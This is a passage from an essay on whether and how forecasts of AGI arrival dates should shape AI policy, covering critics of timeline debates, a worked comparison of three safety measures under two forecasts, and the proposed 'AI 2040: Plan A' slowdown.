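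The last explanation is that forecasters and companies keep supplying dates. Metaculus, a site where people compete to make accurate predictions, publishes a running estimate of when AGI will arrive. Over five years, that estimate fell from about 50 years away to about five. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The prediction for 2026 was too cautious, since AI solved a major open problem in mathematics that autumn. A company that needs investors has a reason to tell them when its product will be worth far more, and much less reason to describe how the product could escape its control.

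Sceptics often answer with dates of their own, as in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. Its arguments include that stock prices do not appear to reflect an expectation of AGI within five years and that AI has had no clear effect on productivity. These are reasonable arguments about when AGI will arrive, but they do not address whether it would cause harm.

No study has tested these explanations against each other, but the supply explanation best fits the two episodes of 2026. In January, the news was that a forecasting model had produced a later date, so people argued about the date. In September, the news was that an employee had resigned and a colleague had agreed with him, and people argued mainly about motives, China and whether to believe the 10%. Journalists and commentators had as little space in September as in January, and dates were just as easy to compare, so neither factor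 explains the change.

### Critics of timeline talk

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. She thinks people worried about AI spend far too much time on timelines. She argues that the risk has been too high and too close for years, so nobody needs a date before acting. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster but worse. She also argues that dates scare newcomers and lead everyone else to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. She suspects people keep returning to the subject partly because it feels like a game.

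The case for a pause depends on the date more than she allows, at least for people who would rather pause later. *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists and questions some of their reasons: more advanced AI could help with safety research during the pause, the world may tolerate only a few months of it, and the public may turn against the idea if the pause comes when the danger seems slight. One problem is that stopping at the last safe moment requires a very good forecast of when that will be. Stopping now requires less foresight, though more is lost if the danger is decades away.

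It may also be the wrong response if AI is a different kind of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose harms include inequality. They recommend making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty first. Elmore would need to answer them with an argument about harm, since even an agreed date for AGI would not show which kind of technology it is.

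Another complaint is that debates about timelines focus on the wrong milestone, AGI. According to Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, AI that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in all the others could cause the first large-scale disasters. A sceptic who expects AGI in 2045 may therefore dismiss a danger that could arrive much earlier. The article cites AI policy researcher Helen Toner's suggestion to think instead about "timelines till things get crazy". That is closer to what people care about, but "crazy" is even vaguer than AGI. A separate timeline for each danger would be more useful, because a biologist and a cybersecurity official have to prepare for different dangers, which may arrive at different times.

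Miles Brundage has argued both sides of the debate over whether timelines matter. In 2022, when he worked on policy at OpenAI, he thought people overrated research on timelines. He argued that most of the useful measures, such as better risk assessments, made sense whether AGI was near or far, and that another survey of experts would persuade few people who were unconvinced by the existing ones. He added that he and his colleagues had correctly expected AI to get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, but this had not helped them prepare very much, because they still had to examine each system once it existed.

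Two years later, Brundage had changed his mind. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he explained that most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent, and pointed to the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. His new reason depends on near dates being persuasive. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang's experiment gives some grounds for doubting that they are, because nearer dates did not generally make people more supportive of government action. Still, a senator deciding what to put on this year's agenda may respond to a deadline differently from someone reading a paragraph in a survey.

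Brundage also used a date for planning in December 2024, when he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that companies would almost certainly build AI that exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He concluded that security should come first, because nobody can govern a model that thieves can copy, and that there was no time for "100 more blue-ribbon commissions". He wanted comprehensive regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. The deadline passed without it, and the case for securing models is no weaker now. But a reader who took the title literally would have had no reason to start work on AI policy in 2026.

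A government can know that a problem is urgent and still not know what to do about it. Amodei recalls that before AI had visible effects, it was hard to convince most policymakers to do anything. He adds that even willing policymakers would have found it hard to design the right policies, because nobody knew exactly what the effects would look like. An accurate date would have helped persuade policymakers to act but done little to help them choose policies.

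### Planning without knowing the date

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that arguing over whether timelines are short or long is a mistake, because the evidence can't settle it and informed people disagree too much. He recommends planning for a broad range instead. His own forecast for AI that could transform civilisation has a median of 2038 and an 80% range that runs from three years to a hundred. He points out that even Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 was very broad. Kokotajlo put the probability at 28% for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Planning only for the likeliest term would mean ignoring almost two-thirds of the possibilities.

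Ord argues that governments should put more effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But he also thinks people should start projects that take years. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have any influence keeps about four-fifths of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who thinks early arrival is much more dangerous than late arrival should value the book even less, because most of the danger would fall before the book could have any influence.

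He also warns that 2035 could look very different from today, with other companies in the lead, another government in Washington and perhaps double-digit unemployment. Those who warned about AI may have lost their influence by then, after so many years without a transformation. He therefore advises them against saying things now that will discredit them if the transformation comes late.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid that risk by giving no date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones and counts the year of arrival among the hard ones. An outcome can be certain even when its timing is not, as when someone drops an ice cube into hot tea and knows it will melt but not exactly when. Their argument depends on extinction being as predictable as the melting ice, which their critics deny.

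Leaving out the date also makes the argument harder to act on. A government that accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument still has to decide whether to give up something valuable this year, and for that it needs at least a rough idea of how soon superintelligence could come. Their demand that development stop now follows from their view of the danger if superintelligence might be close, but it would be strange if everyone knew superintelligence was 200 years away.

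### Three measures and two forecasts

The best argument for caring about dates is that they determine which safeguards can be ready in time. Suppose a government is deciding which of three measures to pursue first:

- a legal power to halt dangerous training runs, which takes a year to set up and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points
- a treaty with inspections, which takes eight years and lowers it by 5 points
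- a requirement that AI companies protect their models from theft, which takes a year and also lowers it by 5 points.

A measure achieves nothing unless it is ready before AGI arrives. The figures are invented, but the two forecasts in the next table roughly follow real ones. The early forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within one year and a 70% chance within eight, much like Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026. The late forecast gives 3% and 35%, much like Ord's. Both assume that AGI arrives eventually. Multiplying the benefit of each measure by the chance that it is ready in time gives:

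| Measure | Expected reduction in risk, early forecast | Expected reduction in risk, late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt training | 1.80 points | 1.94 points |
| Treaty with inspections | 1.50 points | 3.25 points |
| Protection from theft | 4.50 points | 4.85 points |

If the early forecast is right, the power to halt training is worth more than the treaty, because the treaty will probably come too late. If the late forecast is right, the treaty is worth far more. Protection from theft ranks first under any forecast, because it can be put in place as quickly as the power to halt training and is as effective as the treaty. Brundage claims that many policies don't depend on the timeline, which is true of measures like protection from theft.

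The other two, the treaty and the halting power, change order when the chance of AGI within eight years is a little over 60%. A forecaster who moves from 70% to 75%, or from 35% to 30%, gives the government no reason to act differently, so Elmore is right that most updates don't matter. The difference between Kokotajlo and Ord does matter, but the government doesn't have to decide which of them is right. If it gives their forecasts equal weight, the treaty lowers the risk by about 2.4 points and the halting power by about 1.9, so the treaty should come second.

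The mechanism matters at least as much, because it determines how much each measure would help. If the main danger is a terrorist using a model that anyone can already download, it is too late to protect that model from theft, and the government can't use the halting power to recall it. The government would do better to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the deadline for doing so would depend little on when AGI arrives.

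### Choosing a date

Forecasters usually try to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four coauthors proposed that governments choose when it does. Their plan, "AI 2040: Plan A", would delay superintelligence until 2040. As Axios describes it, the major powers would make a deal, with the United States and China agreeing to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would advance slowly instead of racing in secret. AI companies would have to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their safety work.

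The 2040 in the title is thus a target, and a later forecast can't prove it right or wrong. Supporters of the plan have to justify the length of the delay. Someone who thinks safeguards will take five years would see no need to wait until 2040, while someone who thinks they will take 30 would find 2040 too early. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous would object to any delay, since it would postpone any cures superintelligence might find for no benefit. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to defend a view of how dangerous superintelligence is and how long safeguards will take, neither of which a forecaster needs to address.

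Larsen hopes that under the plan, development would take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. The agreement would then bring about something closer to what many sceptics already expect, a long period in which people live with powerful AI and correct its faults before anything more capable appears. Kokotajlo argues that the delay would give society more time to prepare, but a company that kept working in secret could use it to extend its lead.

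The plan also has a timing problem, because an agreement to delay superintelligence has to be in force before superintelligence arrives. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate would be too late if superintelligence were two years away. But quick measures could give slower ones time to take effect. Suppose the government in the earlier example starts with the early forecast, and using its power to halt training slows AI enough to make the late forecast correct. The chance that the treaty is ready in time would rise from 30% to 65%, which is worth another 1.75 points. That nearly doubles the value of the halting power, provided the government also pursues the treaty.

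Kokotajlo and his co-authors know that the politics are difficult, with a gridlocked Congress and tension between the United States and China. Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending the right policy was still good, even if the audience probably won't listen. He has since discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. That estimate now affects any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. If governments did adopt the plan, people looking back from 2035 would find that predictions of superhuman AI in the late 2020s had been wrong, possibly because enough people had believed them.
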